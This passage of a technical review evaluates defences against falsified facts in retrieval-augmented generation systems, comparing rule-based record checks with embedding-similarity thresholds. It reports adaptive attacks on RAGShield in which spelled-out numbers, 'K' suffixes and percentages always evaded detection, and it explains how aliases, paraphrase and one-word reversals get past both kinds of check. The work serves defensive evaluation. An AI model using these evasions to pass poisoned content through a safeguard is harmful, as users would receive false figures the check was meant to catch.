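The test for false alarms has a more serious gap, because the comparison step never ran. The program flagged none of the 100 Wikipedia passages Patil took from a general question set, but those passages contained no government amounts to compare. The paper reports no false positive rate for unaltered tax passages, and a program that flagged every dollar amount would also have caught all 430 changes.

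Some false alarms are likely on real tax text. The registry averages about 11 claims per key, and tax publications contain many worked examples with invented incomes. If the extractor stores those incomes under the same key as an official amount, genuine passages will conflict.

Patil also derives a lower bound on the chance of detection. If the extractor finds a share *R* of claims, a share *P* of its extractions is correct, and the registry has *k* independent sources, then:

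$$
P_{\text{detect}}\ge R\,\bigl(1-(1-P)^k\bigr)
$$

With *R* = 1, *P* = 0.833 and *k* = 3, the bound is 99.5%. The formula assumes that extraction errors in different sources are independent. But the same patterns process every source, so a phrasing that causes an error in one document will usually cause one in the others.

In an end-to-end test, Patil put eight questions to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model gave the altered amount every time without the check and the correct amount seven times with it. The one error with the check occurred because the program failed to match $185.00 with $185, which normalising the numbers would prevent.

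Such gaps are common in this field. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that most used general question-answering data and attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Patil improves on this by using real tax publications. In a separate test, attackers who knew the design got some altered amounts past the extractor.

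### Extracting records with a model

Handwritten patterns can't cover every phrasing, so some systems use a language model to extract facts and fixed rules to compare them. *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that works this way. After each turn of a conversation, a small model lists up to ten facts, each as a subject, a relation and a value. It expresses negation through the relation, as in "no longer has". The facts then go to CLIPS, a rule engine developed at NASA.

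The rules look for a stored fact with the same subject and relation, then compare the values. For a relation that allows only one value, such as "works at", a different value replaces the old one. For a relation that allows several, such as "speaks language", the system keeps both.

A model could recognise that "boss" in (c) and "led" in (g) refer to the chief executive's job, which would let the rules check both statements. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, give a rough idea of how much reading the text can add. They checked 108,675 claims against a knowledge graph, a large collection of records about entities and their relations. A method using 29 hand-made features, such as which entities and relation types were present, reached an accuracy of 66.54%. BERT, an early language model that received the relevant records as text, reached 92.68%. The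 feature-based method was not a full record check, so the gap between BERT and a well-built record check may be smaller.

Models also make extraction errors, as in the example Sultan and colleagues use to explain their system, NeuSymMS. A user says, "I just started a new job at Google in Mountain View." The model extracts the new employer, but it also extracts, with a confidence of 0.85, that the user lives in Mountain View. The rules then delete the stored fact that the user lives in Menlo Park, although the user never mentioned moving. Zhou and colleagues also found that the remaining errors in their software-tracking system came mainly from extraction, not from resolving conflicts. Sultan and colleagues have not yet measured the accuracy of NeuSymMS.

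The rule that the newest value wins, like Shil and Samui's revision filter, suits users describing their own lives but not a trusted store. Statement (b) would replace Ostrov with Lund, and (d) would delete the record of her job. The rule is risky even among agents that share a memory. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a similar policy that always keeps the last value written. It kept a wrong value, although the right one was available, in 12.2% of decided cases on a question-answering test and 23.3% on a synthetic memory test.

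Their own system scores each claim by age, evidence and the source's record, and keeps both claims when the scores are close. That cut the error rates to 3.9% and 12.7%. But it settled only 21% of the question-answering cases and 58% of the memory cases, compared with 89% and 97% for the simpler policy. A check before prompt insertion should only report the conflict and leave the store unchanged.

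### Speed, explanations and small differences

Patil estimates that RAGShield takes about 8 ms per query, compared with roughly 50 ms to compute an embedding and 500 ms for a model to write an answer. The estimate allows 5 ms to extract claims from five passages and about 1 ms to look up each claim, so it covers only about three claims in total. The tax passages that contained amounts averaged 3.3 claims each, so checking five of them would take about 21 ms, still much less than the model takes to write the answer. A system like NeuSymMS loses much of this speed advantage because it needs a model call for extraction, even though its rules run in microseconds.

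A record check can also explain each verdict. For (j), it can report that the text gives a limit of 25 bar and the trusted record gives 15 bar, and a person can check both in seconds. NeuSymMS stores a reason with every decision. Fixed rules also return the same verdict for the same extracted fact and record, so an operator can reproduce an error and correct the rule behind it. The explanation doesn't cover extraction, so if a model wrongly extracts that someone has moved house, the rules will make a bad decision and still give a clear reason for it.

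Exact comparison also detects very small changes. It caught all 86 of Patil's one-dollar alterations, because $15,001 and $15,000 are different numbers.

Approximate matching can miss small but important differences. NeuSymMS treats two values as the same if their spelling is at least 85% similar, which helps it match variant names of employers and places. Similarity is usually calculated by dividing the number of single-character edits by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from one. By that formula, "1,500 kPa" and "1,600 kPa", which differ in one character out of nine, are 89% similar, so NeuSymMS would accept the wrong pressure as a match. Numbers therefore need to be compared by value, even in a system that matches names approximately.

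## How aliases, paraphrase and number formats evade keyword checks

A record check can compare a statement with the trusted store only if it recognises the statement's entity, attribute and value. If it misses any of them, it makes no comparison and passes the statement as "silent". It gives the same verdict when the store has no relevant fact, so nobody notices the miss. Errors across the three parts compound, so software that recognises each part in 90% of statements compares only 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the errors are independent.

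Ordinary writers cause these misses as easily as attackers do. A journalist writes "boss" to avoid repeating "chief executive", and an engineer gives a pressure in whatever unit the gauge shows.

| Part missed | Kinds of wording | Delmar example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Abbreviation, ticker, former name, pronoun, description | "DLMR" in (c), "the firm" in (g) |
| Attribute | Synonym, or a verb instead of a title | "boss" in (c), "led" in (g) |
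| Value | Number words, other units, relative amounts | "1,500 kPa" in (i) |
| Several at once | Paraphrase or implication | "Ostrov handed Lund the keys to the corner office" |

A simple check misses two parts in each of (c) and (g), so fixing only one isn't enough. If the operator lists DLMR as a name for Delmar Foods, (c) still passes because the check also misses "boss".

A record check that looks up limits by unit but can't convert units finds no record in kPa for (i), so it labels the statement silent and lets it pass. This does no harm, since (i) is true. But the check would also pass "The limit is 2,500 kPa", which is the same false limit as the 25 bar in (j).

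### Other names for the entity

*Replace, Don't Expand* (2025) describes a search that failed because of a company's former name. A question-answering system had to find the chief executive of the company that created the iPhone. It retrieved a page titled "Apple Computer", but its list of aliases did not connect that name with "Apple Inc."

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how much such names matter. He tested a memory that replaces an old fact when a newer one arrives, for example when an athlete changes teams. This works only if the software recognises that both statements are about the same person. The test used 468 facts in Wikidata, a public database, that had changed over time, and counted how often the memory returned the current value first. In a second run, every statement about a fact after the first used a short form of the name where one existed, such as "Ebrard" for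 Marcelo Ebrard.

| How the software matched names | Correct with full names | Correct with short forms | Facts scattered over several records (short forms) | Records mixing different facts (short forms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% | 89.3% | 3 |
| Fuzzy match to a list of full names | 96.8% | 71.4% | 13.2% | 35 |
| Alias table | 97.2% | 77.6% | 6.6% | 25 |
| Perfect matching, for comparison | 97.9% | 82.7% | 0% | 0 |

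Both repairs recover most of the loss, but they also mix up more facts. In a check against a trusted store, a scattered fact would be a missed comparison, and a mixed record would be a comparison with the wrong entity, which can cause a false alarm.

Even perfect matching scored only 82.7% with short forms, because the memory still searched for each answer by embedding. When Murshed also used the alias table to identify the entity in the question and fetched its record directly, as a record check already does, the score rose from 77.6% to 91.2%.

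Murshed's alias table contained every short form in the test, which is unrealistic. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, studied about a million records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, and only 13.8% listed an alias. A language model can suggest missing aliases. *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026) tried this with scientific vocabularies such as MeSH, a catalogue of medical terms. In one setting, over 80% of the suggestions matched neither the official name nor a listed synonym. But some referred to a different concept, so the researchers had to filter the suggestions. To limit the number of queries, they asked only about selected entries, less than 0.6% of MeSH.

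Longer alias tables tend to contain more names that fit several entities. In Murshed's table, 3.5% of the short forms, such as "Harris", were ambiguous, but they affected 17% of the subjects. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) reports a similar share, 3.4%, for place names. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) had the same trouble with abbreviations that mean different things in different documents.

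An operator can leave an ambiguous name out of the table and miss some contradictions, or assign it to the most likely entity and accept some false alarms. *Time and Space* keeps all the candidates until further evidence separates them. Its example is a user who calls both a mother and a mother-in-law "mom". A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" doesn't show which of them received the money, but it can when combined with a document that states the family relationship. A check could use the same idea by comparing a statement with every candidate's record and reporting a contradiction only if the statement conflicts with all of them.

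The way software searches for a name also affects how often it makes false matches. Murshed added 6,083 statements about other subjects to the collection. A plain character search, which can match a name inside a longer word, wrongly linked 42% of them to one of the test facts through forms such as "John". Matching only whole words cut this to 2.5%.

### Using context to identify the entity

Entity linking means deciding from context which entity a name refers to. Smith and colleagues compared rules and language models on a related task, deciding whether two records describe the same person, company or ship. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists from many countries, had labelled 755,540 pairs of records. In one pair, two men on a Pakistani list share a name but have different fathers and national ID numbers. The rule-based matcher scored this pair 0.98 out of 1.

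In a sample of the pairs, the rules wrongly matched about 62% of those describing different entities, while the best model, GPT-4o, wrongly matched about 4%. This comparison puts the rules at a disadvantage because OpenSanctions had set the matching threshold low so that analysts would see every possible match, and an earlier filter had already removed the easy non-matches. The models' errors were mostly on names in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and on small data-entry mistakes.

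A model does much worse with less information. Murshed gave the model GLM-4.6 each new statement and four stored candidates, with no list of names or aliases. When the statements used short forms, the model split 52.4% of facts across several records, mainly because it did not match statements that belonged together. Retrieved sentences seldom contain details such as birth dates and ID numbers, which the sanctions records often do, so a model that links names for a check should receive the store's list of entities and aliases along with the sentence.

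*Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) found that another model-based linker sometimes chose an entity that was too broad or too narrow. At Delmar, this could mean confusing the company with its plant. If a pressure limit were assigned to the company, the check would find no matching record and label the limit "silent".

### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy matching, which NeuSymMS uses with a threshold of 0.85, can accept different values as equal and miss two names for the same thing. By the edit-distance formula given earlier, "$115,000" and "$115,500" differ in one character out of eight, so they score 0.875 and count as equal. The same happens when any single character changes in a string of seven or more. "IBM" and "International Business Machines" need 28 edits over 31 characters, so they score 0.10 and count as different.

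The result also depends on how the software cleans the text. Sultan and colleagues mention trimming punctuation before the comparison. If this removed both the dollar sign and the comma, the two amounts would have six characters each and score 0.833, just below the threshold.

Names are harder to match. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested fuzzy methods on 260 organisation names and 429 addresses. They had GPT-4o write a plausible variant of each and a similar string for a different organisation or address. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the different firm was "Mellot Insurance Corp." By the same formula, the variant scores 0.54 and the different firm 0.79, so any threshold low enough to accept the variant would also accept the different firm.

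The four standard fuzzy methods in the test gave variants and impostors similar scores on average. Compared with the best fuzzy method, the larger language models reduced false positives by 92% and increased detections by 11%, but they were more than 10,000 times slower. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which exact and fuzzy matching settle the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. The cascade cut the running time by 45% without losing accuracy. It is still far slower than fuzzy matching alone, so a system that checks many statements per query would need to keep the number of uncertain cases small.

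A more cautious arrangement avoids general fuzzy matching. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a registry of AI models, benchmarks and organisations that looks up each name in this order:

1. Look for the exact string in the alias table.
2. Compare the strings again after removing capitals and separators.
3. Remove suffixes from a short approved list and compare again.
4. Leave the name unresolved and list it for human review.

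The researchers kept the suffix list short so the software wouldn't merge different models with similar names. The last step can't help while a user is waiting for an answer, but an operator who reviews the unresolved names each week can add the common ones to the alias table, which gradually reduces silent misses.

### Other words for the attribute

An attribute usually has fewer names than an entity, but many of those names are everyday words with several meanings. "Boss" can mean a chief executive or someone's immediate manager. If the check treats "led" as a sign of the chief executive's job, it will flag "Lund led the firm's move to new offices". If the operator shortens "chief executive" to "chief", it will flag (f), "Lund is Delmar's finance chief".

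Requiring certain grammar around the word helps. The check could accept "led" only when its object is the company, and "boss" only when the company's name comes before it. Each pattern is narrower than a bare synonym, so the operator needs more of them. For example, the check would miss "the boss of DLMR" until somebody added a pattern for that word order.

### Numbers in other forms

Patil tested RAGShield, the record check for tax and benefit amounts, against an imagined attacker who knows that it relies on fixed patterns. The 139 tests fell into seven classes:

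| Class of wording | Tests | Passed undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike digits | 24 | 0 |
| Numbers spelled out in words | 3 | 3 |
| Relative claims ("increased by") | 24 | 0 |
| Claim split across sentences | 24 | 0 |
| Amount overridden in a footnote | 24 | 0 |
| Percentage of another amount | 16 | 16 |
| "K" for thousands | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 139 | 43 (30.9%) |

In all 43 cases, the program failed to extract the false amount. Whenever it did extract one, the comparison with the registry caught it.

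The overall rate of 30.9% depends on how many tests Patil ran in each class. An attacker who knew the design would choose one of the three classes that always passed. Only three tests used number words, but a separate trial of ten unusual formats gave the same result, with the extractor missing only the spelled-out amount and the spelled-out percentage.

The result for relative claims is surprising, because a pattern can't calculate the total after an increase. The program may be extracting the $500 from a phrase such as "increased by $500", treating it as the whole deduction, and finding that it disagrees with the registry. If so, it would also flag a correct sentence of the same form.

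Patil argues that unusual formats protect the user to some extent, because they confuse the model as well. For a format *f*, let *p*ₑ be the probability that the program extracts the amount and *p*ₘ the probability that the model repeats it in an answer. The attack then succeeds with probability:

$$P_{\text{success}}(f)=\bigl(1-p_e(f)\bigr)\,p_m(f)$$

By this argument, any format that lowers *p*ₑ also lowers *p*ₘ. Patil did not measure *p*ₘ for the formats that passed. The end-to-end trial used ordinary dollar amounts and a model with 1.1 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how a current model handles "fifteen thousand" or "$15.5K".

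Aarnes and Setty (2026) provide evidence against the argument for number words in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They asked models to judge real claims containing numbers against written evidence, before and after converting the numbers between digits and words. GPT-5.4 Pro correctly accepted 78.1% of the true claims in their original form and 81.4% after the conversion. When the conversion also changed the value, making the claim false, the model correctly rejected 86.1% of the claims.

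The much smaller Qwen3-8B, without extra training, also accepted converted true claims about as often as the originals (87.4% and 86.4%). But it rejected only 69.6% of the converted claims made false by a changed value. Judging a claim is a different task from answering a question, but the results suggest that both models can interpret number words well enough to repeat them.

The argument is stronger for percentages. To use "103.3% of the prior year amount", a model has to find last year's amount and multiply. Rounding also changes the result, since 103.3% of $15,000 is $15,495, not the $15,500 in Patil's example. However, a model that did the multiplication would still give the user a wrong deduction.

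### Converting characters, numbers and units

Patil suggests adding new patterns for "K" and "M" and a library that converts number words. These would cover 27 of the 43 successful tests, but not the other 16, which use percentages. A check could handle those only if it could identify the earlier amount each percentage refers to. Similarly, it can't evaluate "ten bar above the old limit" if the store holds only the current limit.

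Each conversion introduces its own errors. Unicode normalisation replaces variant characters with standard ones, which helps with digits in unusual styles. But a widely used form, NFKC, also turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, so "15¹ bar", where the small 1 marks a footnote, becomes "151 bar". NFKC also leaves lookalike letters from other alphabets unchanged, so a name with one Cyrillic letter still won't match its Latin spelling.

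Number formats depend on the country and the field. In a German or Danish document, "1.500 kPa" normally means 1,500 kPa, but an English-language parser reads it as 1.5 kPa. "K" can stand for thousands or for kelvins. The program therefore needs the document's language and the kind of quantity before it converts a number.

Two correct figures for the same pressure can differ even after they are converted to the same unit. Engineers state pressure relative to either the surrounding air or a vacuum (absolute pressure), and the two figures differ by about 1 bar. If Delmar's limit of 15 bar is relative to the air, a document that gives it as 1,600 kPa absolute is correct. A check that only converts kPa to bar would get 16 bar and wrongly report a contradiction.

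### Paraphrase and implication

Suppose the operator fixes every fault that the ten test statements revealed. The check now treats "DLMR" and "the firm" as names for the company, and "run by", "boss" and "led" as references to the chief executive's job. It also converts units and has a field for negation. It would get all ten statements right, but only because the operator wrote the entries after reading the statements.

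A sentence with new wording can still get through. "Ostrov handed Lund the keys to the corner office" contains no company name or job title, yet many readers would understand that Lund has replaced Ostrov. "The plant can safely run at 20 bar all year" doesn't contain the word "limit", but it conflicts with a limit of 15 bar. Adding "handed the keys" or "safely run" to a synonym list would cause false alarms, because Ostrov may only have changed offices and another plant may have a higher limit.

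A language model could turn the first sentence into a record with Lund as chief executive. The verdict would then depend on an inference that may be wrong, as when NeuSymMS inferred a user's home from the location of a new job. A checker can use embeddings to compare whole sentences without first extracting a record or listing every possible wording.

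## Embedding similarity as a contradiction check

To set up an embedding check, the operator embeds every trusted fact once. When a search returns a statement *r*, the software embeds it with the same model *E*, finds the most similar fact *f* in the trusted store *S*, and accepts the statement if the similarity reaches a threshold *τ*:

$$\max_{f\in S}\cos\bigl(E(r),E(f)\bigr)\ge\tau$$

The assumption is that a high score means the store supports the statement and a low score means it conflicts with the store.

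Developers already use thresholds this way, and Frias (2026) gives several examples in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, includes a component that by default accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. LangChain, another toolkit, has a filter that discards a document as redundant at a similarity of 0.95. Frias also audited a working agent system's guard, which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing and raises an alarm if the similarity drops below 0.60.

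The guard flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a rule about participants with chest tightness, and its similarity score was 0.96. A higher threshold would have helped little, because the 56 harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

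Low scores are also hard to interpret, because most low-scoring statements are about something else. "The canteen opens at noon" would score low against both Delmar facts but contradicts neither. A check that treats low scores as contradictions would flag most of a document collection. If the operator labels low scores "silent" instead, the check can only return "supported" or "silent", so it can't report a contradiction.

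### Similar wording and similar meaning

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, measured how far different changes to a sentence move its embedding. They had a language model write sentences, each built around one of 1,200 words, and then alter those sentences in set ways. The table shows their average angles, converted to cosines, for three of the seven models they tested. SBERT and SimCSE are small embedding models, while Llama 3 is a general language model from which the researchers extracted embeddings.

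| Change to the sentence | Same meaning? | SBERT | SimCSE | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | Yes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Active voice changed to passive | Yes | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Whole sentence paraphrased | Yes | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Words shuffled or exchanged | Usually not | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | No | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
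| Negation added | No | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

In all three models, replacing a word with its opposite moves the embedding less than paraphrasing the sentence does. With SBERT, the average paraphrase has a similarity of 0.74 to the original sentence. A threshold low enough to accept it would also accept the average sentence with an added negation, a word replaced by its opposite, or shuffled words.

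*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows the same effect in a single pair of long sentences about grant funding. The sentences differ only in that one has "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 after the researchers negated one of them.

Frias explains that people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of its words. Spool-memory measures shared words using Jaccard similarity. In the audit's test sentences, this averaged about 0.72 between a sentence and its reversal and 0.06 between a sentence and a full restatement. So in the cases that matter most to a checker, sentences with more similar wording have less similar meanings.

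To separate meaning from word overlap, Frias paired each of 20 sentences with two paraphrases and two reversals of its meaning. One of each type had high word overlap with the original, and the other had low overlap. All nine model configurations scored the high-overlap reversals above the low-overlap paraphrases in almost every comparison. With overlap held equal, the two best models scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, while the model in the audited guard did no better than chance.

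Some embeddings therefore do record the difference in meaning, but a fixed threshold can't detect it well. The best thresholds for sentences with high and low word overlap typically differed by 0.26. Frias also tried a rule that took word overlap into account, but its balanced accuracy was 75% on the first set of sentences and only 53% on a set written separately. The exact figures are uncertain because the tests used ten pairs for each combination and one annotator.

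Plain cosine does much better when the agreeing sentence also shares the most words. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, took pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit and paraphrased each by machine-translating it into German and back. They kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised word. For 98.8% of these paraphrases, cosine similarity ranked the matching original above the conflicting version. That ranking requires both versions, but a trusted store normally holds only the true one, so the check has no second score to compare against.

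### Results on the ten test statements

The Delmar sentences have no published similarity scores, so the scores in this table are estimates based on the averages for similar changes. The estimates apply only if the software first replaces phrases such as "the limit" with the full name from the context.

| Statements | Relation to the stored fact | Likely score | Result at a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
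| (b), (d), (j) | Conflict through one name, "not" or number | High | Accepted (error) |
| (i) | Agrees, with a different number and unit | High | Accepted |
| (a), (h) | Agree in different words | Medium | Uncertain |
| (c), (g) | Conflict in different words | Medium or low | Probably flagged |
| (e), (f) | Concern another period or post | Medium | Either result is an error |

SBERT's average for negation is 0.78, so that model might flag (d), "Maria Ostrov is not chief executive of Delmar Foods". The averages for SimCSE and Llama 3 are well above the threshold.

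If the estimates hold, the embedding check catches two of the five contradictions: (c), "DLMR's boss is Peter Lund", and (g), "Since Ostrov left, Lund has led the firm". The keyword check also caught two, (b) and (j). The embedding check catches (c) and (g) only because their wording is unusual. It would probably also flag "DLMR's boss is Maria Ostrov", which is true but whose wording is just as far from the stored fact.

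### The geometric limit

Reversing the rule, so that very high similarity counts as a sign of conflict, could catch near-copies with one changed word, but it could also flag sentences that agree. *SparseCL* (2024) and Banerjee and Usbeck give this standard objection. For example, "The limit is 15 bar" and "The plant may run at up to 15 bar" both contradict "The limit is 25 bar", but not each other. If both are close to the false sentence, they must also be fairly close to each other, so the reversed rule could flag them as conflicting.

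An inequality from Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, shows how close. The angle between two embeddings *x* and *y* can't be larger than the sum of their angles to a third embedding *z*. In terms of cosines:

$$\cos(x,y)\ge\cos(x,z)\cos(z,y)-\sqrt{\bigl(1-\cos^2(x,z)\bigr)\bigl(1-\cos^2(z,y)\bigr)}$$

Suppose the two true sentences each have a cosine of 0.95 with the false one. The right-hand side is then 0.9025 − 0.0975 = 0.805, so the true sentences have a cosine of at least 0.805 with each other. In angles, each true sentence is 18.2 degrees from the false one, so the true sentences are at most 36.4 degrees apart, and the cosine of 36.4 degrees is 0.805.

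For three sentences, this still leaves room for a rule that treats scores of 0.95 and above as conflict and scores from 0.805 to 0.95 as agreement. That room disappears as the number of wordings grows. Take *n* wordings of the true fact and *n* of the false one. Let *b* be the average cosine between the two groups and *w* the average cosine between different sentences within a group. The squared distance between the groups' average embeddings can't be negative, which gives:

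$$w\ge\frac{nb-1}{n-1}$$

If the average similarity *b* between conflicting sentences is 0.95, the average similarity *w* between agreeing sentences must be at least 0.90 with two wordings of each fact and at least 0.944 with ten. As the number of wordings *n* grows, this bound approaches 0.95. In that limit, agreeing sentences are on average at least as similar as conflicting ones, so no band of high similarity can contain only conflicts.

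In principle, an embedding space could place all wordings of the true fact in one tight cluster and all wordings of the false one in another, so that a threshold could separate them. Existing models don't arrange sentences this way. In the table, opposites lie closer to the original than paraphrases do. Even with ideal clusters, a statement about another post or period could be as far from the true fact as a contradiction is. Methods that train embeddings to find contradictions therefore add a second score to the cosine similarity.

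### Changed numbers

Patil tested how embeddings respond to altered amounts, using 174 pairs made from 12 passages in the style of government documents. The average cosine between the original and altered passages was 0.9989 with one model, MiniLM, and 0.9979 with another, BGE. The size of the change made no clear difference to the MiniLM scores:

| Change in the amount | Pairs | Average cosine |
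|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 54 | 0.9989 |
| 1–5% | 31 | 0.9983 |
| 5–10% | 15 | 0.9990 |
| 10–50% | 34 | 0.9990 |
| 50–100% | 14 | 0.9993 |
| Over 100% | 26 | 0.9989 |

When one tax deduction was raised from $22,500 to $72,500, the embeddings of the original and altered text had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. In another 100 pairs made from real tax passages, the average similarity was 0.9996 and the lowest was 0.9974.

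Patil also offers a theorem that is meant to apply to any embedding model that pools token representations. If a passage has *n* tokens and the changed number occupies *t* of them, the theorem limits the movement of the embedding to:

$$\lVert E(d')-E(d)\rVert\le\frac{t}{n}\,B$$

Here *d* and *d′* are the original and altered passages, and *B* is the largest change in any single token's representation. In the proof, the embedding is the average of the token representations, and only the *t* tokens of the number change. Each of them changes the average by at most *B*/*n*, which gives the bound.

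That second assumption is false for these models because they use self-attention, which lets each token's representation draw on the other tokens. Changing "15" to "25" therefore also changes the representations of "limit" and "bar". If all *n* tokens can change, the argument gives a limit of *B*, without the factor of *t*/*n* that would shrink it in longer passages.

The proof also covers only models that average their token representations, although some use a single token's representation instead, and it doesn't show why *B* should be the same for small and large changes in value. Patil's measurements are still good evidence that thresholds miss altered amounts in these two models, but the theorem doesn't extend that finding to every embedding model.

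The paper's "sensitivity gap" of 1,459 times is less informative than it looks because its size depends on how it is calculated. Patil defines the gap as the change in the number divided by the change in the embedding, so counting in cents instead of dollars would make it 100 times larger. Patil also describes it as a ratio of percentages, which removes the dependence on units, but the result still depends on how the distance between embeddings is measured. The $50,000 increase is a change of 222%. Dividing that by one minus the cosine, the measure in Patil's results, gives about 13,000, while dividing it by the straight-line distance between unit-length embeddings, the kind of distance in the theorem, gives about 120.

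Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested more models with a different task. They wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. They then rewrote the set in 17 other number formats. Across 13 models, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

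The average was exactly 50% for four-digit whole numbers, but the best model reached 74% for tenths such as 0.8. Embeddings can therefore contain some information about the size of a number. Extra training on financial text did not clearly improve the results.

The rest of the sentence seems to mask differences in the number. Deng and colleagues put each whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding and compared the embeddings of neighbouring values. The cosine similarities varied for the numbers alone, but were nearly all close to 1 for the full sentences. Trusted facts have the same problem because they normally name an entity and an attribute as well as a value.

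### Negation, opposites and swapped roles

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then compared the first sentence with its negation and with its human-rated partner. The partner was nearer to the first sentence than the negation was in 77% of cases when it was a close paraphrase, but when it was only roughly equivalent, the negation was nearer in 52%.

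Harder tests combine negation with opposites. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, built SemAntoNeg, a test with 3,152 entries based on pairs such as "I am not guilty" and "I am innocent". A model has to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing gives 33%. Cao's eight models averaged 59%. A larger model built on the language model Qwen2 reached 82%, while two older embedding models scored about the same as guessing.

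Cao improved these scores without retraining the models. Cao measured how much each dimension of an embedding helped place paraphrases closer than negations, then gave the most helpful dimensions more weight. With 1,000 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the average score for the eight models rose from 59% to 75%, and the Qwen2 model reached 87%. In a separate test on simple negations, reweighting raised accuracy from 77% to 82% but slightly reduced agreement with human similarity ratings. Cao therefore suggests using the weights only for tasks that depend on negation. The weights don't address changed names or numbers.

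*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests 29 embedding models on several kinds of altered sentences. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and turns the result back into text. The table gives the share of cases in which the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was.

| Alteration | At least as close as a paraphrase |
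|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation added | 29% |
| Roles swapped ("The tiger bites the snake") | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a broader term | 9% |

These rates also depend on how many of the original words the paraphrases keep. Li and colleagues used one set whose paraphrases kept most of them and another whose paraphrases kept far fewer. On a combined score where 1 is perfect, the model LaBSE got 0.97 on the first set and 0.54 on the second. An operator who tests a check only on light rewordings could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

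In biomedical search, *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) likewise found that embeddings lose negation when the topics are very similar. The researchers therefore added a separate word-based search.

### Plausible errors in generated answers

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a related use of embeddings, checking whether a generated answer is faithful to its source documents. The check combined embedding similarity with an NLI model and a comparison of individual tokens. Sinha set a separate threshold for each test set so that the check flagged about 95% of the false answers, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged.

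| Test set | Source of the false answers | False answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped in from other questions | 96% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Written by GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Written by six language models | 95% | 88% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |

Embedding similarity alone also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval, with both the open model BGE and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Flagging 95% of all answers at random would have been no worse. With a lower target, the combined check caught only 81% of the false answers and still flagged 90% of the faithful ones.

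The swapped answers were easy to detect because they came from other questions and were therefore less similar to the documents. ChatGPT's false answers stayed on topic and differed mainly in the facts. A language model asked to judge the HaluEval answers flagged 67% of the false ones and 7% of the faithful ones, so the texts contained enough information to tell many of them apart.

Sinha compared answers with whole documents, whereas a trusted-store check compares single statements with short facts, so these percentages don't carry over directly. Some of the false answers may also be unsupported rather than contradicted, and a trusted-store check would label those "silent". The contrast between the test sets is still useful to an operator, because a test that uses random false statements about Delmar would measure whether the check can recognise a change of topic. The check could get a perfect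 score on that test and still accept a wrong pressure limit.

### Two ways past the threshold, and a better use for the score

False statements can get past the check by being too similar to the trusted fact or too different from it. A minimal edit, such as changing 15 bar to 25 bar, leaves the statement so close to the fact that the check accepts it. An alias or a heavy paraphrase may lower the statement's similarity to the fact it contradicts enough for a "silent" verdict, or may leave a different fact as the nearest match. If the store also listed the head of DLMR's works council, "DLMR's boss is Peter Lund" might match that entry instead of the one about Ostrov.

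Moving the threshold can't solve both problems. A threshold high enough to reject the wrong pressure limit would also reject nearly every accurate paraphrase, and a lower one would label more incorrect near-copies "supported".

The high similarity between a false statement and the true one makes a threshold fail, but it is useful in a search. When a false limit has a cosine of 0.999 with the true one, a search for the false limit retrieves the true one, which shows the error. In Cao's data, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a sentence on a different topic in 99% of cases. Embeddings can also find a stored fact that shares few words with the retrieved statement, which a keyword search would miss.

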